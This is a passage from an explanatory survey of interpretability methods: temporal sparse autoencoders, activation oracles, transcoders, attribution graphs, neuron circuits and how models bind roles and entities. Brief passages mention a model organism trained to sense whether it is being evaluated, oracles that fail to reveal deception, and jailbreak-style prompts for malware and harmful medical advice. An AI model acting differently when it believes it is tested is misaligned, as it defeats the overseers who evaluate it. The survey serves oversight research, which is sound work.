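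Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 and on Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters. The table gives results for Gemma. "Change between tokens" is the average of each latent's largest jump, relative to how much the activation changed.

| Measure | Temporal | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 75% | 75% | 76% |
| Score for automatic labels | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
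| Change between tokens, high-level latents | 0.10 | 0.15 | – |
| Change between tokens, low-level latents | 0.15 | 0.12 | – |
| Change between tokens, all latents | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The dictionary as a whole is barely smoother than the others. The added term mainly gathers the steady latents in the high-level group. Probes on a few latents were better at identifying an exam question's subject and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech.

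The researchers also joined a Latin passage by Newton, a genetics question and part of the Bhagavad Gita into one text. The most active temporal latents changed at the boundaries between passages, and one labelled "worship and spiritual practices" was active in the Bhagavad Gita passage. The top Matryoshka latents fluctuated throughout all three passages. In a similar combined text, some temporal latents stayed active after the subject had changed, which could mean that the model still carried information about the earlier passage.

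To see whether steadier latents are useful, Bhalla and colleagues examined an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. The latents more active on rejected answers included one labelled "crime and malicious activities", but also one labelled "legal and formal language". The second turned out to track length, as rejected answers were longer, averaging 49 tokens compared with 38 for chosen ones. In a steering test with 30 concepts, temporal latents gave a better balance between expressing the concept and writing coherently than Matryoshka latents. With strong steering, the Matryoshka latents often made the model repeat one token. However, a language model judged success by each dictionary's own labels, and one of the two Matryoshka dictionaries had narrower labels that were harder to satisfy.

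For each training example, the method needs the previous token's activation as well as the current one, so batches must be smaller to fit in the same memory. Absorption was slightly more common than in the Matryoshka autoencoder, but the difference was well within the variation between tests. Researchers must also choose how far back the comparison should reach. Comparing each Pythia token with a random one from roughly the preceding 25, instead of the one immediately before it, raised accuracy by 0.11 at identifying which question a token came from but lowered it by 0.10 on parts of speech.

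### Whether ordinary latents miss the context

Defenders of ordinary sparse autoencoders can object that the independence assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. The encoder reads only the current activation, but that activation already contains information that attention added from earlier tokens. An ordinary latent could therefore be active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". The assumption is also only a prior, or starting expectation, so training can still produce a latent that stays active for a hundred tokens if reconstructing the activations well requires one.

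Lubana and colleagues' own results support the objection. Ordinary codes agreed somewhat with the slow component and partly recovered the arrangement of words in the random walks. The temporal latents of Bhalla and colleagues are stronger evidence. After training, their encoder works like an ordinary one and has no access to the previous token, yet its latents follow topics across whole passages. Each activation must therefore already have contained this information in a form that an ordinary encoder could extract.

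But the same comparison shows that the objective matters. The temporal and Matryoshka dictionaries explained the same share of the variance in Gemma's activations, but their latents behaved quite differently. When several dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, the other terms in the loss determine which one is learned. The independence assumption therefore makes latents for lasting context less likely to emerge, but latents can still respond to context. A sparsity budget that is too small for the local variation is a stricter limit, because an accurate autoencoder then has to switch latents regardless of the other terms in its loss.

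### Describing an activation in words

Even with better latents, someone still has to work out what a list of them means in a particular text. Some researchers instead train a language model to describe the activation directly. Each description is for one input, so it doesn't have to hold in other contexts.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced a general version of this approach. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. Researchers make the oracle by using LoRA to train a copy of the model they want to explain on examples with known answers. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, where researchers insert the activations, followed by a question in ordinary language.

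The study trained oracles for four models, including Claude Haiku 3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. It used about a million examples, with activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model. Training took 10 hours on one high-end chip for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the equivalent of 90 hours for the Llama model.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) follows a newer recipe that inserts activations from every layer into the corresponding layers of the oracle. Questions about the user make up 37.5% of the training examples. In another 37.5%, the oracle predicts the surrounding text from the activations, so nobody has to write the answers. In the rest, the oracle predicts the model's reply or next reasoning step.

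It is harder to check an answer when nobody knows what the activation represents. One solution is to use a model that researchers have trained to have a known trait. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether such a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use. Oracles may favour whichever option comes last, so the study asks the question in both orders and averages the difference between the two logits. If "evaluation" leads by 2 logits when it comes last and trails by 1 when it comes first, its average lead is 0.5, and the order of the options affected the answer more than the activation did.

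Free descriptions are harder to score. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' answers were too generic to check. It also describes how to reduce invented details by sampling several answers and keeping only those that mostly agree.

An oracle's samples can all agree even when its answer is a guess. An oracle that has learned to recover text from activations could work out what the text was about and then answer from general knowledge. For example, given the activations from "She can't stand coffee, so the waiter brought her a cup of", an oracle might recover most of the sentence and answer that the model is about to write "tea", because that is what the oracle itself would write. It would give the same answer in every sample even if the model were about to write "coffee".

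Two controls could expose such guessing. Researchers could ask an ordinary language model the same questions, giving it only the text, and count only the oracle's advantage over that model as evidence that the oracle uses more than the text. They could also keep the text fixed and change the model being explained, for example by training it further to answer differently. If the oracle's answers then change correctly, it must have used a difference in the activations. Oracles suit this second control because researchers can apply them to retrained versions of a model without retraining the oracle.

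Oracles can also leave out information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can describe, and reports fine-tuned oracles that fail to mention particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention deception is therefore weak evidence that the activation contains no sign of it. As with a probe, even a correct description doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

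## Tracing how features act together on one input

Researchers trace circuits to explain how a model uses the information in its activations. A circuit consists of some parts of a model and the connections through which they affect one another and the output. The basic claim in a circuit explanation is therefore "the Dallas latent activated the Texas latent, which raised the logit for 'Austin'", rather than "the Texas latent was active".

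The connections between latents can distinguish explanations that list the same latents. Suppose latents for Dallas, Texas and capitals are all active when a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may have first identified the state as Texas and then identified its capital. Or it may have memorised that "Austin" tends to follow questions about Dallas, in which case the Texas latent was active but didn't affect the answer. Only the first explanation includes a connection from the Texas latent to "Austin".

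### Transcoders and fixed weights

To draw a connection between two latents, researchers need to measure how much one contributes to the other. Sparse autoencoders don't readily provide this measure, because the earlier latent affects the later one through an MLP block, whose nonlinearity changes the strength of the connection from text to text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent in one text. That single case doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do.

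Their solution is to replace the MLP block with a transcoder. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but training compares its result with the block's output instead of with the activation it reads. The activation zᵢ of latent i depends on its input direction eᵢ, and the latent then adds zᵢ times its output direction dᵢ to the result. The latents now do the block's nonlinear work, so whatever latent i adds to the residual stream reaches a later latent j at the same token directly:

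contribution of i to j = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The product in brackets is a weight that stays fixed after training, while the activation depends on the input. If dᵢ is (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ is (0.5, 0.25), the weight is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Latent i then contributes 1.5 to latent j in a text where its activation is 3, and nothing in a text where its activation is 0.

Latent j can still respond differently to the same contribution, because it applies its ReLU to the sum of all contributions. If the others add up to −2, a contribution of 1.5 leaves it inactive. If they add up to 1, the same contribution raises its activation from 1 to 2.5. With transcoders, context therefore still has an influence, but only through which latents are active and what their contributions add up to, not through the weights.

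The weights can also show, without any example texts, what a latent responds to. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one latent's input direction by the embedding of every token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder latents. The different training target therefore didn't seem to make latents harder to understand.

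A connection between two tokens has to pass through attention. Its strength is the attention weight from one token to the other, multiplied by another fixed product. If researchers fix the attention weights at their values for a particular text, the contributions are still additive. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses this to trace the circuit for one input without approximating any nonlinear function.

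### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) developed these ideas into a method that explains a single model output with an attribution graph. It applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used the method on Haiku for a series of case studies, including the one about Dallas.

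To build a replacement model, the researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents each read from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token. The researchers then put the transcoder in place of the model's MLP blocks. For the 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same token as the original about half the time, when tested on tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

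The replacement's outputs differ from the original model's too often for it to explain that model reliably, so the researchers correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values the original model computed. They also add the difference between each MLP block's real output and the transcoder's prediction. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs or labels. The corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, so this match isn't evidence that the graph is correct.

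The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the most likely next tokens. The strength of each connection from a latent is the latent's activation times a weight that includes the paths through attention. A latent's incoming connections add up to its value before the threshold is applied.

**Pruning.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To find the important ones, the researchers ignore the signs and express each connection as a share of the target's total input. If 60% of the input to "Austin" comes from Texas, and 90% of the input to Texas comes from Dallas, the path from Dallas through Texas to "Austin" has a strength of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. Keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence usually removes nine tenths of the nodes, though hundreds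 often remain.

The researchers then manually group latents that play similar roles in the prompt. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents respond to "digital" in different contexts, but they form one group because only the word's initial D matters here. The simple chain from Dallas through Texas to "Austin" also comes from such grouping. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping too, but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

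**Intervention.** Finally, the researchers change a group's activations in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas latents with latents for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". That is hard to reconcile with a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. (The graph also contains a weaker direct path from Dallas, so the model may use both routes.)

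Ameisen and colleagues found a more complicated graph for 36 + 59. One path works out the final digit from 6 and 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for the final digit 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98 without changing the tens digit, which is consistent with separate paths. The new final digit, 8, is what 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the latents for 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2. The graph correctly predicted which digit would change, but not its new value.

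### How strong the checks are

With attention held fixed, the connection between two latents is by definition the linear effect of one on the other, so an intervention that changes the first will nearly always change the second as predicted. A stronger test checks whether the change then spreads to further latents and the output as the graph predicts.

Setting a group to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers typically set it to the negative of its original value. They also tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. These choices make it easier to confirm that a group matters, but they don't show that it has exactly the strength shown in the graph.

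In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every latent in the graph, one at a time, instead of choosing interesting groups, and measured the effect on later latents. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. In another test, they made the same small change in the corrected replacement model and the original model. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the agreement got much worse over several layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for nearby steps than for long chains.

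Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most of the published case studies come from these successes, so they show what the method can find but aren't typical of its results.

Even a useful graph leaves a lot out. For a representative prompt, which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through latents, and the rest came from error nodes. Pruning removes more. In a graph for another acronym, completeness, which measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The simplified diagrams are smaller still, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour they explain.

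Sometimes the errors hide the cause of a behavior. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused.

Standard graphs also leave out inactive latents, which can be part of the explanation. For example, Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for familiar people suppress them. It answers questions about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" latents are inactive. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin".

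### Why a token receives attention

An attribution graph that holds attention fixed shows what information moved between tokens, but not why. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows little more than that the name occurred earlier. It leaves out the useful explanation that "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before.

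Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by dividing up the attention score. An attention head compares the query from the current token with the key from an earlier one. If latents with strengths aᵢ describe the current token and latents with strengths bⱼ describe the earlier one, the score is

score = sum over all pairs i, j of aᵢ bⱼ wᵢⱼ + terms for constants and errors

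where wᵢⱼ is a fixed weight for the pair in that head. Suppose a latent for "yellow" has a strength of 2 at the current token, a latent for "banana" has a strength of 3 at the earlier one, and their weight is 0.5. The pair adds 3 to the score. If either latent is inactive, the pair adds nothing. The contribution belongs to the pair, so dividing it between the two labels would be arbitrary. (For two parts that are each on or off, the weight is exactly the interaction term.)

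Haiku answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if the question says "red". Kamath and colleagues found two sets of attention heads that respond differently to the two questions. Yellow and banana together raise the attention score in "concordance heads" and lower it in "discordance heads", while red and banana do the reverse. Concordance heads activate a latent for plausible properties, and discordance heads activate one for statements that don't fit. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

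The latents on "banana" that fed into these two results differed somewhat between the questions, but those differences did not explain the different answers. The relevant difference was which heads carried the information. To test this, the researchers suppressed a "yellow" latent and added a "red" one only in the queries of these heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the latents for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads made the model suggest other typical names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". When the researchers held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads. The other heads had evidently been compensating, as heads in GPT-2 did when researchers removed its name-copying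 heads.

The method explains a token's score better than it explains how much attention the token finally receives. Tokens compete for attention, so one can receive more simply because another's score falls, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Connecting the scores to the rest of the graph is also difficult, because information can take an enormous number of routes through attention heads between distant latents. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing a sparse autoencoder at every layer, but the strengths of the connections through MLP blocks then depend on the text again, a problem that transcoders had solved.

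Other researchers are also trying to explain attention through features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the small part of each token's activation that causes a head to attend to that token. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) also writes a head's computation as a weighted sum over pairs of features, then turns the pairs into readable rules. In each rule, one feature followed later by another makes a particular output feature more or less likely. These rules apply to any text that contains the pair, so they are a step towards explaining the head beyond a single prompt.

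### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers who use transcoders have to train a second network and account for its errors. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether they could use the model's own neurons instead. The usual objection is that individual neurons respond to unrelated things, so a circuit of neurons would be too large or confusing to use.

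They tested this on subject–verb agreement in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The model has to choose "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent", including in sentences where other nouns come between subject and verb. The researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. They set every neuron outside the circuit to its average value and computed

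faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

Here m is the right verb's average lead over the wrong one, in logits, and "none" means that every neuron has its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's lead. For example, if the lead is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron at its average and 3.6 with the circuit, the score is 0.9. The researchers also applied the formula to everything outside the circuit. That score should be close to 0. A higher score would mean that the circuit leaves out something that can produce some of the lead without it.

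About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both scores, and the circuits were about as small as those made from sparse autoencoder latents. Much of the difference from earlier results came from two choices. The first was to use the hidden neurons of each MLP block, whereas many earlier comparisons had treated each coordinate of the block's output as a neuron. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was a better way to estimate each neuron's effect, which treats the model's nonlinear functions as fixed multipliers for the given text.

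The result weakens one argument for learned dictionaries, but a small circuit isn't necessarily an understandable one. A neuron that responds to citations and Korean text might do one useful thing in sentences about parents, and knowing its role there would not help much in predicting what it does elsewhere. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task, and the test sentences came from the same templates as the first 300 pairs. The Dallas task is better evidence that neurons can be interpretable. In Llama, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

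### Describing the groups automatically

Researchers had still labelled these circuits by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and labelling. For each neuron and prompt, the system lists how much every earlier token contributes to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token.

These lists cover more of the context than the usual evidence for a label, which is a set of short excerpts and the tokens that a neuron promotes directly. Arora and colleagues tested 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 and found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's strongest activations only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the activation came from tokens further back.

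ADAG groups neurons whose lists are similar on both the input and output sides. It combines the two similarities, s and t, using their harmonic mean, 2st/(s + t). A pair with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. ADAG therefore separates neurons that respond to the same words but affect the output differently. A language model then describes each group, and ADAG checks how well the description predicts the group's lists.

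On the Dallas task and similar questions about other cities, the automatic descriptions predicted contributions from the input about as well as human labels did, and they predicted contributions to the output better. The table gives correlations between predicted and true contributions for four of the eight groups, and the average for all eight.

| Group | Input, human label | Input, automatic | Output, human label | Output, automatic |
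|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Say "Austin" | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average of all eight | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The comparison favours the automatic descriptions, because ADAG writes several for each group and keeps the highest-scoring one, while the human labels are only a word or a short phrase. The groups also aren't sharply separated. On a scale where 1 means clearly distinct groups and 0 means overlapping ones, ADAG's method scored 0.19 with 64 groups. The researchers chose the number of groups themselves.

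Automatic labelling makes it practical to examine many graphs, including graphs of behaviour that nobody has explained yet. Arora and colleagues used ADAG to find groups of neurons involved in Llama's response to a prompt that gets it to give harmful medical advice, and could use them to steer the model. But the descriptions still cover only the prompts that ADAG analysed.

### Whether a circuit carries over to other prompts

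An attribution graph records what happened on one prompt. Its attention patterns, its error corrections, and the activations that determine which latents appear all come from that prompt. The same task with different wording may therefore produce a graph with different parts.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". They looked for a general "say 'during'" latent that was active on all twelve, but found only latents that were active on some of them. Latents from larger transcoders tended to be more specific. Researchers who group latents by hand can give the same label to different latents in different graphs, which makes the graphs look more alike but makes it harder to tell how far the mechanism generalizes across prompts.

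Earlier researchers had studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire built a graph for this one sentence, took the most influential latents, and measured each one's effect on prompts with about 100 different starting years.

One latent from the graph promoted large numbers in general, almost regardless of the starting year, so it favoured 62 even when the war had started in 1790. It had seemed to favour later years, and its strongest examples fit that description. Another latent contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. It promoted endings from about 10 to 30, which helps for 1711, and Goodfire suggests that similar latents may cover other ranges. Neither latent makes the general comparison that a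 reader might infer from the graph for 1711. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* likewise tests the parts of the Dallas graph on prompts with related concepts in varied contexts, instead of relying on the original sentence.

The fixed weights between transcoder latents seem to offer a way round the problem, since they don't depend on a prompt. But a large weight can connect two latents that are never active together, in which case it has no effect on any real text. Ameisen and colleagues found many such weights, even among the largest. To filter them out, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the two latents are active together:

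adjusted weight = weight × average(aᵢaⱼ) / average(aⱼ)

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the earlier and later latents. The adjusted weights were easier to interpret, but some very small weights became important just because the latents often occur together. The adjustment also hides suppression, because if one latent always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together and the adjusted weight is zero.

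Fixed weights worked best for addition, where the researchers could check all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99. Latents for answers ending in 5 receive input from latents for pairs of final digits such as 6 and 9, or 7 and 8. This arrangement applies to many problems, and there is a mathematical reason for the intermediate step. Before the threshold, a latent that reads two numbers x and y directly has the value

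h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + b

so h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4). If the latent is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive. At least one value on the right must then be positive too, so the latent is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It can't detect a sum of 5 in one step without making mistakes. Latents for particular pairs of digits solve this, and later latents can combine them.

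Some attention heads also keep their roles across quite different tasks. The concordance and discordance heads that Kamath and colleagues found for bananas behaved similarly when Haiku checked whether 18 + 5 = 23, although the pairs of latents were different. At "23", latents for numbers in steps of five interacted with the latent for "5" or, in the false version, "6". This suggests that the heads compare properties in general, though the researchers don't yet know which kinds.

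The evidence that findings from one prompt transfer to others is therefore strongest for narrow families of prompts, such as two-number additions or sentences from the same template. For heads that check whether things fit together, the evidence covers a few different subjects. A graph from ordinary text supports a hypothesis about similar texts, but researchers still have to test it on them.

### Different graphs for the same output

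Several circuits can reproduce an output equally well. In the earlier toy example of a sum capped at 1, with both parts active, a circuit with only part a and a circuit with only part b each have a faithfulness of 1. Both fail the second test, because removing either part leaves the output at 1. Only the circuit with both parts passes both tests. Backup paths in language models can cause the same ambiguity, so a circuit that reproduces the output may omit half of the mechanism.

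These tests give no basis for choosing between graphs that divide the model into different units. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with transcoders trained separately at each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark", the separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with latents in the first layer that write directly to later layers.

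The shorter graph is easier to read and usually attributes less of the output to error nodes. For the "telephone" prompt, latents from the cross-layer transcoder carried 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output, compared with 37% for latents from the separate transcoders. But only the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other. If the original model works this way, the shorter graph describes its steps less accurately, even though it explains more of the output.

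The same model can also look different in neurons and in latents. In GPT-2, earlier researchers found neurons that, for many starting years, raise the scores of later years and lower the scores of earlier ones. Some of Goodfire's latents raise the scores of large numbers in general, while others compare numbers only within a narrow range. Both sets could describe the same computation, just as two dictionaries can rebuild the same activation, or the transcoder may have learned a different method that gives similar results.

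The Dallas circuit is more consistent. Researchers found a step from the city to the state and another from the state to its capital in Haiku, in another Anthropic model and in Llama, using latents or plain neurons. They often looked for these steps when they grouped the parts, but the steering results in Haiku and Llama don't depend on the grouping alone. None of these studies searched systematically for other graphs that fit equally well. The sequence from Dallas through Texas to Austin therefore has better support than any particular list of the latents or neurons that carry it out.

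## How models represent relations and combinations

If a model represented a sentence by adding up one direction for each word, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would have the same activation:

dog + bites + man = man + bites + dog

A list of active latents can also omit how concepts relate. Latents for "dog", "bites" and "man" could be equally active for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so a reader of the list couldn't tell who bit whom. Keeping track of which role or property belongs to which thing is called the binding problem.

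One solution is to give each word a separate direction for each role, such as "dog as agent" (the one that bites) and "dog as patient" (the one that gets bitten). The two sentences would then have different sums. But 10,000 words in 20 roles would need 200,000 directions. And if the two directions for "dog" were unrelated, what the model learned about dogs as agents wouldn't carry over to dogs as patients.

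### Tensor products

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed building each combination from a vector for the role and a vector for its "filler", the thing that occupies the role. The idea also applies outside sentences, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of the number 3 in the role of numerator.

To combine two vectors, Smolensky used their tensor product, a matrix that contains every entry of the first multiplied by every entry of the second. Suppose the vectors are

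dog = (1, 0), man = (0, 1), agent = (1, 0), patient = (0, 1)

In the table, a slash separates the two rows of each matrix. The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out.

| Sentence | Agent | Patient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog bites man" | dog: (1 0 / 0 0) | man: (0 0 / 0 1) | (1 0 / 0 1) |
| "man bites dog" | man: (0 0 / 1 0) | dog: (0 1 / 0 0) | (0 1 / 1 0) |

The sums now differ. Multiplying a sum by the vector for "agent", a step called unbinding, picks out the sum's first column. That column is (1, 0), or "dog", for the first sentence and (0, 1), or "man", for the second.

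The disadvantage of tensor products is their size. If word and role vectors each had 1,000 entries, their tensor product would have a million, far more than a model's residual stream has. Researchers who look for tensor products in real networks therefore assume that the network compresses them.

### Looking for tensor products in trained networks

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested this idea by fitting the formula

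h = Wt + b

to a network's activations h. Here t is the sum of tensor products written out as one long list, and W and b are a learned matrix and a learned constant. They began with small networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. The formula explained 94% of the variation in the activations. When the researchers replaced the real activations with the formula's approximations, the networks still produced the right sequence 99.97% of the time.

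They then used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula explained more than 90% of the variation in three embedding models, and more than 60% of the variation at the full stop in three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. In one embedding model, replacing one given subject with another moved the embedding in nearly the same direction regardless of the rest of the sentence, with an average cosine of 0.89.

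These results suggest that each word's contribution depends on its role and that the contributions roughly add up. They are weaker evidence that the models combine separate vectors for words and roles. If the word vectors have enough entries, W can give each word an unrelated direction in every role, so the formula would fit equally well if a model had separate directions for "dog as agent" and "dog as patient".

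Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for shared vectors in OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes can read the whole board from its activations. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, held by the current player or held by the opponent, so the probes use 192 directions. Lee and colleagues replaced these with one vector r for each square, one vector f for each state, and a learned map from the activation to a matrix B. The score for a square having a particular state is

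score = r · (Bf)

This probe matched the linear probes' accuracy of 99% with 58% as many parameters. But most of that saving needn't come from shared structure. Only the differences between a square's three scores affect the answer, so two directions per square are enough, which already cuts the parameters by a third. The vectors for the squares are better evidence of shared structure, because plotting them revealed the board's rows and columns. When the researchers used the probe to change a square's state in the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board with almost no errors, although ordinary linear directions worked just as well.

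Handling new combinations is a more demanding test for a model. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) studies scenes with two objects. A sum of concept vectors can show which concepts a scene contains but not how they combine into objects. For example, a red square next to a blue circle would have the same sum as a blue square next to a red circle. The models that generalised to new combinations were those whose embeddings fitted a simple formula that multiplies concept vectors. This is a correlation across models, but it fits the idea that reusable parts and a common rule for combining them help models generalise.

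### Marking which tokens belong together

A transformer has a separate activation for each token, so it doesn't have to fit a whole sentence into one vector. It can also mark the tokens that belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found such marks in Meta's LLaMA models. In their main task, a prompt states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the activations for the k-th name and the k-th country are

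name activation = vector for the name + bₖ

country activation = vector for the country + cₖ

The vectors bₖ and cₖ are the marks. They encode which pair a token belongs to, but no information about Alice or France. The model answers by finding the country whose mark matches the name's.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second marks by averaging over many prompts, then used it to swap the marks in the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. Swapping the marks on only the names or only the countries should make the model mix up the pairs, while swapping both should restore the original pairs.

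| Marks swapped | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors in place of the estimated difference had almost no effect. The marks also worked when the researchers transferred them between tasks, and they appeared in every sufficiently large model from two families. However, the models solved one question-answering task differently.

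### Retrieving the right item from a long list

Two pairs are an easy case. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They distinguish three ways to retrieve an answer:

- A positional mechanism finds the place in the list that the question is about and retrieves the item there.
- A lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to retrieve the item that goes with it.
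- A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer's own token.

All three normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers copied the activation at the last token of one prompt into the same place in another, just before the model retrieves its answer. In a short example, the prompt that receives the activation is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The activation comes from "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

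| Mechanism | What the copied activation supplies | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second place in the list | jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

The positional mechanism was almost enough by itself to determine the answer for groups at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. The positional mechanism determined only about 20% of the answers there, and many of the other answers came from groups close to the right place. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism mattered most when it was the first.

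This difference arises because attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can receive information about "Tim", but not the reverse. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name that carries information about tea.

A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie", so the researchers repeated the experiment with an answer, "cod", that didn't occur in the receiving prompt. Copying the activation from the same layer didn't make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The activation at the earlier layer apparently held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the receiving prompt.

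Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the three mechanisms were enough to explain the models' answers by building a formula that adds up a score from each. The positional score is spread over neighbouring groups, while the other two each favour a single group. The researchers compared the formula's predictions with the answer probabilities of a small Gemma 2 model, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.95, compared with 0.44 for a version that used only the exact position and 0.50 when every group was treated as equally likely.

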